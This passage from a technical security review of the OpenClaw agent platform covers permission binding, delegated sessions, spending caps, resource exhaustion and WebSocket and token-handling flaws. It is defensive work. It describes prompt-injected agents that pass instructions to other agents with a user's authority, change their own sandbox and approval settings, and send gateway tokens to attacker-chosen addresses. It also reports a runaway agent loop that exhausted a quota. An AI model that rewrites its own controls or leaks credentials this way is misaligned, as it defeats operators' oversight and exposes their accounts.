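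If the version numbers are dates, OpenClaw made these repairs over eight weeks, each covering one part of the action. An operator who relies on approvals or on OpenShell should run at least the last version in the table, since an earlier one may bind a permission to the arguments but not to the file.

### Causes that Trail of Bits still found in September

The mismatch between check and use persisted into late summer. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, which OpenClaw fixed in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own account, lists the recurring causes. In some cases, the platform checked something other than the resource or action it later used. In others, it had several internal names for the same thing or lost permissions during a multi-step request.

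A permission check can miss a rule when one thing has several names, and this is easy to overlook because every name is correct. A platform might know one conversation by its session key, by the chat service's thread number and by a short label that the operator chose. Suppose the operator blocks a tool in that conversation under the label, and a request arrives under the thread number. The check finds no rule under that number, so the request succeeds if the platform allows whatever no rule forbids. The shortened command options that got past OpenClaw's allowlist in February worked in much the same way, since the platform had a rule for one spelling and none for the other.

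The remedy is to convert every name to one standard form as soon as it enters the platform, and to use only that form in rules and comparisons. The platform must also convert existing settings, as OpenClaw had to do when it replaced Telegram usernames with numeric IDs. A reviewer can test for the flaw by writing a rule under one name and making the request under each of the other names.

### Restrictions that do not reach the next agent

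An agent can hand part of a task to a child session, a separate conversation in which another run of the agent does that part and reports back. This is a common kind of multi-step request, and the platform has to decide whose permissions the child session gets.

Suppose the operator has configured a group chat so that the agent can't edit files from it. Someone in the chat asks for a change to a file, and the agent starts a child session to make it. The child session doesn't belong to the group chat, so if the platform gives it the general default permissions, it may be able to edit the file, even though that person couldn't have got the first agent to do so directly. Each session may pass its own check, but the platform should check the child session against the group chat's restrictions.

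ClawBeat's summary doesn't say whether any of the flaws Trail of Bits found involved a child session, but the cause it describes, permissions that don't carry over properly, would produce this result. A child should be able to do only what its parent could do, minus anything the child's own settings forbid. A reviewer can test this by starting a child from a restricted session and having it try every tool the parent lacks. The same test makes sense for scheduled jobs and messages to other agents, because these also let work continue outside the session where it began.

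OpenClaw disclosed a flaw in how its agents message each other. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that when one agent wrote to another agent's session, the platform stored the message as if a user had written it, because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between user and assistant. Neither the receiving model nor the code that builds its long-term memory could distinguish another agent's instructions from a user's. Someone who had manipulated one agent could therefore give other agents instructions that appeared to carry a user's authority.

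The fix labels each message as coming from an outside user, another session or the platform itself, and the code accepts only those three values. It also adds a short note to messages from other sessions before the model reads them, and leaves those messages out when it builds the agent's memory. The note gives the model better information, but it is only text, and the model might ignore it.

Suwansathit and colleagues would go further and label every piece of text that reaches the model, so the platform can use the labels to decide which tool calls to allow. That would turn a hint into an actual check. But a model combines what it reads, so if a tool call draws on both the operator's request and a web page, the platform has to decide which label applies. Choosing the less trusted label is safe, but an agent would lose many of its tools as soon as it opened a web page, and most operators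 wouldn't accept that. Using the operator's label instead would bring back the original problem.

The protection an approval prompt offers depends partly on who answers it. According to OpenClaw's May documentation, seeing an approval request in a chat doesn't by itself give someone the right to answer it. On Discord and Telegram, only designated approvers can answer. In ordinary Slack, Matrix or Microsoft Teams conversations, people who may already give the agent commands can also approve its requests, and this can include the person who asked for the work. If that person answers the prompt, they may still notice that the model has misunderstood or been manipulated, but their approval isn't an independent check on what they wanted.

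### Permissions that last too long

When an operator permanently allows a command, OpenClaw has to decide what to save. Normally it saved the location of the approved program. For programs it recognised as launchers, whose only purpose is to run other programs, it saved the program being launched instead. But in February it didn't recognise programs that contain many separate tools in one file, so it saved the location of the whole file, which covered every tool in it. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that if an operator permanently allowed one harmless use of such a program, later uses could run arbitrary commands without asking. The fix saves the inner program where OpenClaw can identify it and otherwise saves nothing, so the operator gets another prompt next time.

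Even when the code works as intended, a permanent approval can permit more than it appears to. OpenClaw's documentation shows an entry saved from a permanent approval. The entry keeps the text of the original command, a search for one word, but it matches only the program's location, so it would also permit searches for anything else. OpenClaw can also save an entry that matches the exact arguments. This protects the operator only if no broader entry exists for the same program, because a command that doesn't match the narrow entry can still match the broad one.

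Unanswered requests expire after 30 minutes by default, but the documented fields of a saved entry don't include an expiry date. They do show when the entry was last used and for what command, so an operator can find old entries and delete them. OpenClaw also has a stricter setting for interpreters, which always requires approval for code written directly into a command and doesn't automatically save a permanent entry for it.

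Revoking a permission may not stop work already under way, because many programs read a user's permissions when a task starts and keep them until it ends. This hardly matters when a task takes a second, but an agent may work for hours. An operator who removes a colleague from the allowlist at noon will expect the work that colleague started at eleven to stop. According to ClawBeat, one of the main lessons of the Trail of Bits review was that a platform must recheck permissions during long-running work so that a revocation takes effect immediately. OpenClaw had already disclosed a flaw in which a paired device could regain its authority through a session that was still open.

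The natural place for this check is before every tool call. It should cover child sessions and commands waiting for approval, because both may act on behalf of someone who has since lost access. Revoking access can then stop work partway through, for example with only half the invoices renamed, so the platform also needs to tell the operator what the agent had finished. A check before the next tool call doesn't affect a command that is already running, so the developers have to decide whether to end it or let it finish.

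### An agent that can change its own settings

All these bindings depend on rules that the agent can't rewrite. The flawed tool in CVE-2026-45006, which let the agent change the gateway's settings, relied on a denylist of forbidden changes that the developers maintained by hand. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, the list didn't keep up as settings were added, which left sensitive ones unprotected. A manipulated model could change how commands ran, where the platform sent credentials and which operator policies applied.

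A changed setting also remains in force after a restart, whereas an injected instruction normally stops having an effect once its text has left the agent's context and memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7, while Corgea shows 8.8.

OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) describes an earlier gap in the denylist that let the agent change the sandbox policy, the gateway's authentication and which plug-ins were enabled, among other things. OpenClaw fixed the gap in version 2026.4.20 and replaced the denylist with an allowlist in 2026.4.23. The earlier flaw has a score of only 6.0, although turning off a sandbox seems about as serious as anything the later one allowed.

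Version 2026.4.20 also fixed another flaw. Snyk, a company that sells code-scanning tools, reports that variables in a project folder could override OpenClaw's own runtime controls if someone started the program from a folder an attacker had prepared. Snyk classifies this flaw, too, as an incomplete list of forbidden inputs.

The allowlist that replaced the denylist stops the agent from helping its operator with most of the configuration. People who don't like editing settings files will miss that help.

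Before a fix in February, a caller who could send commands to a node could also use that route to change the rules about which commands needed approval. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the code had treated permission to run commands as permission to change the policy for running them. The fix removed the editing functions from that route and added an explicit refusal of such requests. The researchers recommend requiring a separate, more trusted protocol for any remote change to approval rules.

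As another safeguard, OpenClaw takes its command policy from both the general settings and a separate approvals file on the machine where the command will run, and applies the stricter one. If the file requires a prompt every time, a change to the general settings shouldn't remove the prompt. The operator has to write the strict policy into the file, because OpenClaw uses the general settings for anything the file leaves out. The file protects best when the agent works in a sandbox that doesn't include it, since an agent with full command rights could probably edit it.

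### One policy point, and the cost in prompts

Most of the repairs so far add a missing comparison in one place. Suwansathit and colleagues propose a more general change, in which every request carries a record of who started it, the requested action and its parameters, and a single part of the platform decides whether to allow it. They base this proposal on three flaws in the gateway and its connection to nodes. None was rated critical, but together they could give an attacker control of the machine, because each layer checked only its own part of the request.

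A single decision point would help with several of the problems that Trail of Bits found. It could hold one standard name for each thing, carry the original caller's limits into child sessions and look up current permissions before each action. Reviewers would also have much less code to read. But every tool and plug-in would have to send its requests through the decision point, and older plug-ins that don't supply the full record would stop working until somebody updated them. A mistake in the central code would affect everything at once. OpenClaw's stored plan for commands on nodes is a small version of the idea, and extending it gradually seems more realistic than rebuilding the platform.

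The central decision also has to be made soon enough before the action, because a request that was acceptable when the agent made it may no longer be acceptable after half an hour in an approval queue. Some checks still have to happen at execution. A shared policy can specify which folder is permitted, but only the code that opens a file can confirm that the file is really in that folder.

Prompts are probably the harder problem to manage. Each tighter binding means the operator is asked about something that used to run without a prompt. If the agent corrects a typo in the invoice script, the old approval no longer applies, and the operator has to review the script again. Someone who gets twenty such requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them, or turn prompts off. OpenClaw's auto mode reduces the number of prompts by having a second model judge unlisted commands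 first, but that model can also be manipulated.

Binding ensures that only approved code runs, but an operator may still approve a long script on a phone screen without understanding it. It makes sense to reserve prompts for actions a person can judge quickly, such as sending a message to a named recipient or deleting a particular folder, and to let longer scripts run in a sandbox that contains only the files they need.

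## Checking limits on spending, memory and running tasks

An agent can pass every permission check and still do harm by performing a permitted action too often or on too large a scale. Fetching one web page is harmless, but an agent that fetches pages all night can spend the operator's money, fill the disk and use up an account's quota with an outside service. A reviewer therefore needs to find out how the platform counts use of each of these resources and what it does when the count reaches the limit.

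Some of the resources are on the operator's own machine. Attachments and conversation records take up memory and disk space, every command starts at least one process, and a sandbox adds containers that also need memory and disk space. When one of these runs out, the platform usually slows down or crashes, so the operator soon notices. Model use is easier to miss because the platform keeps working while the bill grows.

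Operators who pay for models by subscription risk using up their quota. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, OpenAI lets OpenClaw users run their agents on a ChatGPT subscription for $23 a month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred its Pro and Max subscribers from doing the same, arguing that a flat price can't cover agents that make thousands of calls a day.

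On a subscription, a runaway agent may cost nothing extra but still leave its owner without a model for days. *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes what happened when a user asked the company's coding agent for a fairly small change. The agent announced what it would do, condensed the conversation to make room, then announced much the same thing again. It repeated this for hours and used the whole weekly quota.

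### Why agents use so much

Before each step, an agent sends the model everything that has happened so far, so each call tends to cost more than the last. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and every step adds another 5,000. The model then processes 325,000 tokens over ten calls and 1.15 million over twenty, so twice as many steps cost about three and a half times as much. Many providers charge less for text they have processed recently, which reduces the increase but doesn't remove it.

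Smith (2026), writing for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, summarises a study that found this effect on a large scale in coding agents. The agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a model that answered coding questions in a chat, and most of the cost came from the tokens they read rather than those they wrote.

Retries are expensive for the same reason, because each one sends the full text again. One user, Mojabi, describes an agent whose standing instructions and tool definitions had grown to about 48 kilobytes. When a call failed, the agent retried around 20 times, sending more than 60,000 tokens each time, and spent a day's budget in minutes without producing anything. The retry loop had no limit and sent no alert. Mojabi noticed only when the provider's usage page showed a spike.

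Scheduled runs multiply usage even when nothing goes wrong. In Paperclip, a platform for running many agents, a "heartbeat" wakes an agent at a regular interval. Paperclip's *Heartbeats & Routines* lists three other triggers: an assigned task or new comment, a request from a person or another agent, and a scheduled routine that hands the agent work. Only the heartbeat timer wakes an agent when nothing has happened. Paperclip's *Costs* guide for users notes that a heartbeat every 15 minutes makes roughly four times as many calls as an hourly one. Many of those calls may only establish that there is nothing to do.

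Sub-agents add to token use because each one needs its own instructions and can retry separately, often at the same time as the others. Third-party add-ons can also increase token use. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured token use 2 to 16 times above normal on three models when OpenClaw ran an untrusted add-on.

### Measuring, warning and refusing

Software companies use the word "budget" for tools that only measure spending, tools that send a warning, and tools that block further use. On GitHub's billing page, a checkbox labeled "Stop usage when budget limit is reached" controls whether a budget blocks use. If an administrator leaves it unchecked, GitHub calls the budget "soft" and sends alerts but lets use continue.

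A budget that stops work can still act too late if spending data reaches the platform slowly. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that its caps use estimated costs because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear on a billing report. Microsoft, introducing its TokenOps cost-control system, argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway run because the total is known only after the run has finished. That fairly describes caps that rely on billed costs, but a cap could stop a run if the platform updated the balance after every call.

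Docker's tool for running agents tracks usage during the run. Docker's *Budget* lets an operator limit money, tokens or working time, and whatever the operator doesn't limit is unlimited. There is no budget by default. In a sample record from Docker, a run with a $0.0300 limit stopped at $0.0312, just after crossing the limit.

That overrun is only 4%, but overruns can be much larger. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) reports tests that the software company Orbyt Labs ran in September 2026 with a one-cent ceiling. The ceiling stopped the agents only after estimated use had reached about 48 cents in one case and 40 cents in another. These were estimates of subscription use, not money that anyone paid. Bartak acknowledges that the company's test protocol was wrong to describe the ceiling as a reservation, meaning that the system set money aside before spending it.

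How far an agent can exceed its limit depends on how much it can spend between checks. Even a very low cap therefore offers little protection if the platform checks the total only after a long task.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a task runs every 30 minutes, and each run makes ten model calls of 60,000 tokens at $3 per million tokens. Each call costs $0.18, so a run costs $1.80 and the 48 runs in a day cost $86.40. Nothing is broken and no single run looks expensive, but the task costs $2,592 over a 30-day month.

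The operator first sets a limit of $2 per run, which never triggers. The limit would let the platform refuse the twelfth call of a run stuck in a loop, but it does not restrict the number of ordinary runs, which is the source of the spending. The operator then adds a daily cap of $50. Its effect depends on when the platform compares the cost with the cap.

| Limit | Work done in a day | Spent |
|---|---|---|
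| None, or $2 per run | 48 runs | $86.40 |
| $50 a day, checked after each run | 28 runs | $50.40 |
| $50 a day, with the cost of each run reserved in advance | 27 runs | $48.60 |
| $50 a day, with the cost of each call reserved in advance | 27 runs and 7 calls of the next | $49.86 |

Checking late costs the operator only 40 cents when runs happen one after another, but it costs more when they overlap. Suppose $2 of the daily budget is left and five runs start at the same moment, each costing $1.80. Each run passes the balance check before the platform has charged for any of the others. Together they spend $9, which is $7 more than was left. If the platform had reserved $1.80 for the first run before letting the second one check, only 20 cents would have been available, and the other four runs would have stopped.

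This is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, but it involves a bank balance instead of a file. The gap between the check and the use can be long because a platform may run other tasks while it waits many seconds for a model's reply. A reviewer should look for code that reads the balance in one step and changes it in another.

### Reserving money before a call

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, taken from public GitHub issues about 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026. The collection can't show how common overspending is, because Khan looked only for cases where it had happened. Two people labelled the cases independently. They agreed well on which were confirmed incidents but only moderately on the causes, so the count is more reliable than the breakdown by cause. Eleven of the incidents involved the race in the example, where an agent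 hands work to several others that share a budget.

Khan also reproduced the race in an experiment, where parallel agents that didn't coordinate their checks overspent in all 30 trials. Three coordinated versions never overspent. One of these was an ordinary Python counter with a lock, which lets only one task at a time check and change the balance. Khan's solution is a Rust library that makes the compiler reject a program in which two agents use the same share of a budget, which protects developers who forget the lock. With a single agent, a four-line counter did just as well. None of the 21 frameworks is written in Rust, so most reviewers will have to check that the lock is there.

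OpenAI published instructions for a similar method in August 2026. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives each task its own budget, because a limit on a whole project can't determine whether one task can afford its next call. The controller handles each call in four steps:

1. It counts the tokens it is about to send.
2. It works out the highest possible cost, using the most expensive input price and the longest answer it will permit.
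3. It reserves that amount, or refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small.
4. After the reply, it records the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget.

The guide gives an example, with invented prices, of a customer-support ticket with a budget of 2 cents. The first reply could cost 1.46 cents, so the controller reserves that much, but the reply costs only 1 cent. The controller refuses the second reply because it could also cost 1.46 cents and only 1 cent is left. If the second reply had also cost 1 cent, it would have fitted the budget exactly, so a controller that never overspends has to refuse some work that would have stayed within budget.

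How much work a platform turns down depends on how accurately it estimates costs. The default method in Khan's library reserves four to six times the actual cost, so a business that spends $500 a day might have $3,000 reserved. A method that learns from earlier calls typically reserves about twice the cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own tool is nearly exact but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. In the example with the $50 cap, a platform that reserved five times the cost of each run would stop after 23 runs instead of 27, with $8.60 unspent.

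Reasoning models make the estimate harder because they generate text that the user pays for but doesn't see. According to Khan, the usual output limit doesn't reliably cover this hidden text, so the real cost can exceed the amount reserved. OpenAI counts these reasoning tokens as output and relies on the output limit to contain them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but as a sensible fallback, OpenAI's controller blocks the rest of the run if a call costs more than the amount reserved.

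If the controller can't determine what a call cost, it keeps the money reserved and abandons the run. This can happen when a request times out on the operator's side, because it may still be running at the provider. The controller also requires the developer to turn off automatic retries, which could create charges it doesn't track. When several machines share a budget, they need a shared store that checks the budget and reserves money in a single operation, because a lock works only within one program. The controller covers only model tokens, so if the provider charges a separate fee for web searches it runs for the agent, that fee would need its own limit.

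### Paperclip's $1 cap

A cap can also fail because the platform records usage incorrectly. In a published test, a Paperclip agent used $5.00 of model time against a cap of $1.00, but Paperclip recorded the spending as zero, so the cap could not trigger however often the platform checked it.

The likely reason is that Paperclip records $0 per call for runs that use a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, because the provider doesn't charge for them individually. This would explain the result if the tested agent used a subscription login. Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run*, from late November 2026, still documents this as the way the product works, with operators entering the subscription fee in a separate ledger.

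This is defensible as bookkeeping, but as a safety limit it leaves out every agent on a subscription, even though such an agent can still exhaust its owner's quota. Paperclip already has information it could use to limit these agents. Its *Costs* guide describes pages that display the tokens each agent has used and, for some subscriptions, how much of the five-hour or weekly quota is left. But the budgets are in dollars, so the platform measures this use and never blocks it. The guide also recommends moving predictable work to a subscription to save money. The cap then no longer covers that work, perhaps without the operator realising it.

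The problem is smaller for agents billed by the token. According to Paperclip's developer reference, also titled *Costs*, the component running an agent typically reports its cost after the work has finished. In the product page's example, an agent with a $50 cap has spent $47 when a $6 run finishes, which brings the total to $53 before the pause takes effect. Any other runs in progress add to that total. Paperclip reduces the overspending by holding back new work under a limited budget while it records the cost of a finished run.

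A June 2026 copy of the users' guide says that an agent "won't spend a cent beyond what you allow". The product page contradicts this, and operators should follow its advice to set each cap low enough that they can tolerate one more run.

The general fix is to treat an unknown cost as unknown. A platform that can't price a run in dollars can still limit the run's tokens, model calls or running time, which it can count without using the provider's billing system. Docker's budgets already allow limits on tokens and time.

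### Checking size before using memory

Resource exhaustion accounts for only 3% to 4% of OpenClaw's published flaws, and most cases involve data from outside. In two of the advisories on GitLab's list, OpenClaw had a size limit but applied it too late.

In one case, OpenClaw received images and other media as base64, a way of writing binary data as text. It decoded the text into memory before comparing its size with the limit, so even oversized files took up memory. The check can easily come first, because every four characters of base64 decode to at most three bytes, so the length of the text gives the maximum size in advance.

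When OpenClaw downloaded media from a web address, it loaded the whole response into memory before enforcing the size limit. The platform can't know the size beforehand, since the server may report a false size or none. It has to count the bytes as they arrive and close the connection when they reach the limit.

Two further advisories describe missing or incomplete limits. Several of OpenClaw's webhook handlers, which receive messages that outside services send to the gateway, accepted request bodies without a strict limit on size or time, so a stranger could use up memory without logging in. A size limit alone is not enough, because a sender can keep a connection open by delivering a small message very slowly. The advisory's word "unified" refers to a related problem, which is that each handler read requests in its own way, much as each chat adapter checked senders in its own way. If all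 the handlers shared one function for reading requests, developers would need to add the limit only once.

A small compressed archive can contain a huge amount of repetitive data, so its compressed size is a poor guide to the disk space it will need. OpenClaw unpacked archives during installations and updates without strict limits on processor, memory or disk use. A safe unpacker limits the total size and number of files as it writes them, and deletes what it has written if it has to stop.

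Logs can grow too. Before version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw copied parts of some failed connection requests into its log without limiting their length. The advisory mainly addresses a different danger, that a model might later read the log and follow instructions in it, but a length limit helps with both problems.

Under OpenClaw's reporting rule, these memory flaws are more clearly security failures than uncontrolled spending is, because a stranger who can crash the gateway has crossed a security boundary.

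### Login attempts, processes and containers

Rate limits protect passwords as well as computing power. An attacker who can make a thousand guesses a second will find a weak password much sooner than one limited to five a minute. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) describes a way around such a limit in OpenClaw's gateway. A caller could bypass it with a login that mixed two kinds of credential, and so keep guessing the shared password. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.31.

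The record rates the flaw 3.7 (low) under one version of CVSS and 6.3 (medium) under another, and lists no effect on availability. The harm would come from an attacker guessing a credential, not from overloading the gateway. An operator with a long random password was at little risk. To prevent this kind of bypass, the code should count every failed login before it identifies which credential the caller used.

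A platform that starts processes must also end them, so it needs to know which ones it started. OpenClaw's command-line tool once cleaned up by searching the whole machine for processes that matched a pattern and ending them, without checking that they were its own. According to GitLab, on a shared machine this could end unrelated processes that happened to match. A platform should record each process's identity when starting it, and end only the processes on that record. It can also use the record to refuse to start another process when too many are already running.

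A container leak occurs when a platform creates a container for a task and doesn't remove it afterwards. One leftover container may do no harm, but a scheduled task that leaves one behind every 30 minutes will leave 336 in a week.

Eykholt and colleagues found a denial-of-service flaw of this type in OpenClaw, but they mention it only in passing and don't explain what triggered it or which versions had it. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute also lists a denial-of-service flaw in OpenClaw, numbered CNNVD-2026-18369523 in China's national vulnerability database. The institute rates the flaw's severity as high but gives no cause in its table. The two may or may not be the same flaw.

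These descriptions are too short for an operator to check a particular version against them, but the operator can still check for leaks in general by counting the containers before and after a task. The count should return to its starting value whether the task succeeds, fails, times out or is cancelled. Clean-up code often works when a task succeeds but misses one of the other cases. In case clean-up fails, the platform can give each container a maximum lifetime and refuse to create more than a fixed number.

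### Limits that leave room for wanted work

Agent platforms need several limits because each covers different cases. A per-run limit catches an agent stuck in a loop, and a daily cap catches a schedule that runs too often. A cap on simultaneous tasks protects memory and processes. Child sessions should draw on the budget of the session that started them, because otherwise an agent that has reached its limit can continue by delegating. Retries need a maximum number and a growing delay between attempts.

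A platform can delay unproductive work instead of stopping it. In Paperclip, if two runs on the same issue finish without visible progress, the next attempt to restart that work has to wait, at first for two minutes and eventually for up to 30. This slows a loop but doesn't end it, so a spending cap is also needed. One run every 30 minutes is still 48 runs a day, the same number as in the $86.40 example.

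Every hard limit will sometimes stop work the operator wanted. In the worked example, the $50 cap stops the task at 1:30 p.m. if the day's first run is at midnight. If the task watches for urgent messages, any that arrive after that go unread until the next day. Reserving money for each call instead of each run uses more of the budget, but it stops the last run after seven of its ten calls. That may be fine for a summary but harmful for a job that moves files or pays invoices. Such jobs should reserve enough for the whole run before they start, or at least be able to stop at a safe point and report what they finished.

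A spending cap can also help someone who wants to disable the agent. If strangers in a group chat can make it do expensive work, they can use up the day's budget and leave the operator without an agent, although the operator loses less money than without a cap. Separate budgets for each chat or sender would limit the damage, and a small reserve for the operator's own messages would let the operator keep using the agent while fixing the problem. The command that stops the agent shouldn't need a model call.

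Paperclip warns the operator at 80% of a budget by default. In the example, the warning would come after the 23rd run, shortly after eleven in the morning, giving the operator more than two hours to decide what to do before the cap stops the task. The operator could raise the cap, but might do better to run the task once an hour, which would cost $43.20 a day and stay within the $50.

Only a person should be able to raise a limit, since a manipulated agent could otherwise remove its own limit. Paperclip follows this rule and also keeps a paused agent's tasks assigned to it, so the work isn't lost. But its budgets reset on the first of each month, and an agent that was paused only for overspending then restarts automatically. If an unfixed loop caused the overspending, it can resume with a full month's budget. Paperclip's guide advises operators who don't want the automatic restart to pause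 the agent by hand before the month ends.

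## Checking how the platform implements its protocols

Permission checks and spending limits only work if the platform knows who sent a request. The protocol that carries the request handles part of identifying the sender and leaves the rest to the developers. A developer who assumes the protocol handles more than it does will leave out a check that nothing else performs.

OpenClaw uses four main kinds of connection.

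| Connection | What it is for | What the developers must add |
|---|---|---|
| WebSocket | Browser pages, command-line programs and paired devices talk to the gateway | A check on which website a browser connection comes from, and on what each later request may do |
| HTTP interface | Other programs send the gateway single requests | Authentication of every request, with the same scopes as on WebSocket |
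| Webhook | A chat or telephone service reports an event | A check of the sender's signature, and a way to reject repeats |
| MCP | Agents and other programs call tools | A decision about who may use each tool, and the user's consent |

The OpenClaw flaws in this section are faults in the implementation, which an update to the product can fix. A flaw in a standard affects every product that follows the standard correctly, and operators can only avoid the feature or wait for a new version of the standard. Several of the OpenClaw flaws arose where a standard leaves a decision to the developer, so other platforms could easily have them too.

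### Why a website can reach a local gateway

Browsers normally let a script on one site read another site's responses only if that other site allows it. They tell sites apart by their origin, which is the combination of protocol, hostname and port.

WebSocket is an exception. When a page opens a WebSocket connection, the browser sends the page's origin in a header that the page's script can't change, but leaves the server to accept or refuse the connection. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, a technical report for Oasis Security, points out that most WebSocket servers never check the header. Under the WebSocket standard, servers meant for particular sites should check it, so a gateway that accepts every origin isn't following the standard's advice. A standard that refused unknown origins by default would have been safer, though.

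Browser makers have started to close this gap, but unevenly. According to Luz, in early 2026 Chrome and Edge asked for the user's permission before a public page could make ordinary requests to local services, but didn't yet ask about WebSocket connections. Firefox's new prompt covered WebSocket, but was on by default only for people who had chosen strict tracking protection. Safari blocked the usual unencrypted connection from a secure page to the local machine. These details will have changed since. The gateway still has to make the check, because its developers can't choose their users' browsers.

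An origin check works only against web pages. Any other program can set the header to any value, so the gateway still needs a token or password. Paperclip's hostname check doesn't replace the origin check, because a page that connects openly from another site doesn't need a misleading hostname.

### CVE-2026-25253 and "ClawJacked"

Two OpenClaw flaws from early 2026 both allowed a website to take over an agent, and some writers treat them as one.

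CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in the control page, which operators use to manage OpenClaw in a browser. The page accepted the address of the gateway it should connect to from the link that opened it. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the page connected as soon as it loaded and sent the operator's stored access token to whatever server the address named. Keeping the gateway on loopback didn't prevent this, because the operator's own browser made the outgoing connection.

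Since version 2026.1.29, the page has required the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) also lists that version as the fix. OSV files the flaw under the package's old name, clawdbot, so a reviewer who searches only for "openclaw" may miss it.

A stolen token still works after the update is installed. depthfirst, a security company that reported the flaw, advises operators in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) to replace any token that may have leaked. The token carried admin rights, and the gateway's own interface controlled the approval prompts and the choice of sandbox, so anyone with the token could turn off both protections without finding another flaw.

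The second flaw works in the opposite direction. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a hostile page could connect to the gateway on the visitor's machine and guess its password. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the maintainers' advisory, lists three gaps that made this possible:

- The gateway checked the origin only for some types of client. Luz explains that these were the control page and the web chat, because command-line programs and phone apps don't run in a browser. But callers stated their own type, much as some had declared their own scopes.
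- Wrong passwords from the same machine didn't count towards the limit on login attempts.
- The gateway approved new devices on the same machine without asking anyone.

All three gaps come from treating a local connection as the operator's own.

The missing limit on password guesses made the largest difference. Luz measured more than 300 guesses a second, fast enough to try 100,000 passwords in about five minutes. OpenClaw's ordinary limit allowed ten attempts a minute, with a five-minute lockout for anyone who exceeded it. If every ten guesses led to a lockout, trying that many passwords would take about five weeks. Oasis Security adds that the gateway didn't log the failed attempts.

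The flaw affected only gateways that used a guessable password, so an operator with a long random token was in little danger from it. Oasis Security writes that OpenClaw rated the flaw high, but the published advisory lists it as moderate and calls it "serious, but conditional". The lower rating seems fair for OpenClaw's users as a group, though someone with a short password was at greater risk.

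| | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-32025 ("ClawJacked") |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in 2026 | 1 February | 26 February |
| Reported by | depthfirst and one other person | Oasis Security |
| Direction | The operator's control page connects to the attacker's server | The attacker's page connects to the operator's gateway |
| How the attacker gets in | Stolen access token | Guessed password |
| First fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

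Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, call CVE-2026-25253 "the ClawJacked vulnerability". They attribute it to the gateway's lenient treatment of loopback, which fits the Oasis finding, but then describe a link that steals a token, which fits the other flaw. Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, uses the name only for the Oasis finding. Oasis Security's disclosure doesn't use the name.

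The dates may explain the mistake. The paper by Ying and colleagues is dated 16 March, and NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* was published three days later. While they were writing, the Oasis finding probably had no published CVE number, and CVE-2026-25253 was already well known. NVD's entry for the newer number links to the same advisory and code change as the Oasis finding, which confirms that there are two flaws. Paganini gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, but the advisory, NVD and Oasis Security all give 2026.2.25.

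Both flaws involve a missing check on the origin of WebSocket connections. The researcher at depthfirst found that the gateway accepted these connections from any site, so an attacker could use a stolen token even against a gateway that listened only on loopback. The advisory for that flaw mentions only the new confirmation prompt as the fix. When Luz examined the gateway later in February, it still checked the origin for only some clients. If OpenClaw had extended the check to all browser connections in January, the Oasis attack would probably have failed at the first step.

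Version 2026.2.25 extends the origin check to other clients that connect directly from a browser, counts their failed logins and no longer approves their devices silently. Connections forwarded by a trusted proxy still work differently. OpenClaw has had other flaws in its exceptions for such proxies, so a reviewer should test those connections separately.

### Where the gateway token may go

The confirmation prompt protected the control page, but other parts of OpenClaw also connected to gateways and sent them credentials. In February, the developers fixed a similar flaw in the agent's tools. Suwansathit and colleagues show that a tool call could include a gateway address, and the platform would connect to that address and send its token. A hostile web page could therefore get the model to send the token to an attacker. Their argument for a single policy point is based on a chain of gateway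 flaws that starts with this one.

According to GCVE's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), the platform now accepts only two kinds of address from a tool: a loopback address on the gateway's configured port, or the remote gateway that the operator has configured. Even so, two later advisories describe credentials going to the wrong place:

- In April, OSV's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026) described a fault in the set-up process for remote gateways. If the user declined to trust a gateway that the program had found on the network, its address still appeared, already filled in, at the next prompt. The user had to accept it there before any credentials went out, and the maintainers rated the flaw medium.
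- In July, GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described a function for forwarding message actions that could send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address chosen by the model. Another program on the same machine may be listening at such an address.

All four flaws come from storing a token separately from the address it belongs to. If the platform saved them as a pair and sent the token only to that address, a new address from a link, a tool or a set-up screen would have no token, and the user would have to log in again. That would annoy people who move their gateway often, but it would also protect code that nobody has thought to check, which repairing individual functions can't do.

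Checking an outgoing address is difficult because one machine can have several valid addresses in different notations. Suwansathit and colleagues count seven advisories in the February set in which OpenClaw's filter for internal addresses recognised the usual notation but missed another. The platform should convert addresses to one standard form before comparing them, as it should the names of conversations and commands.

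### Webhooks without a valid signature

When someone calls the agent's phone number, the phone company Twilio can notify the platform through a webhook, an HTTP request sent to an address the operator has registered. Anyone who learns the address can also send requests to it, so services usually sign their messages. The service computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver verifies the code before acting on the message.

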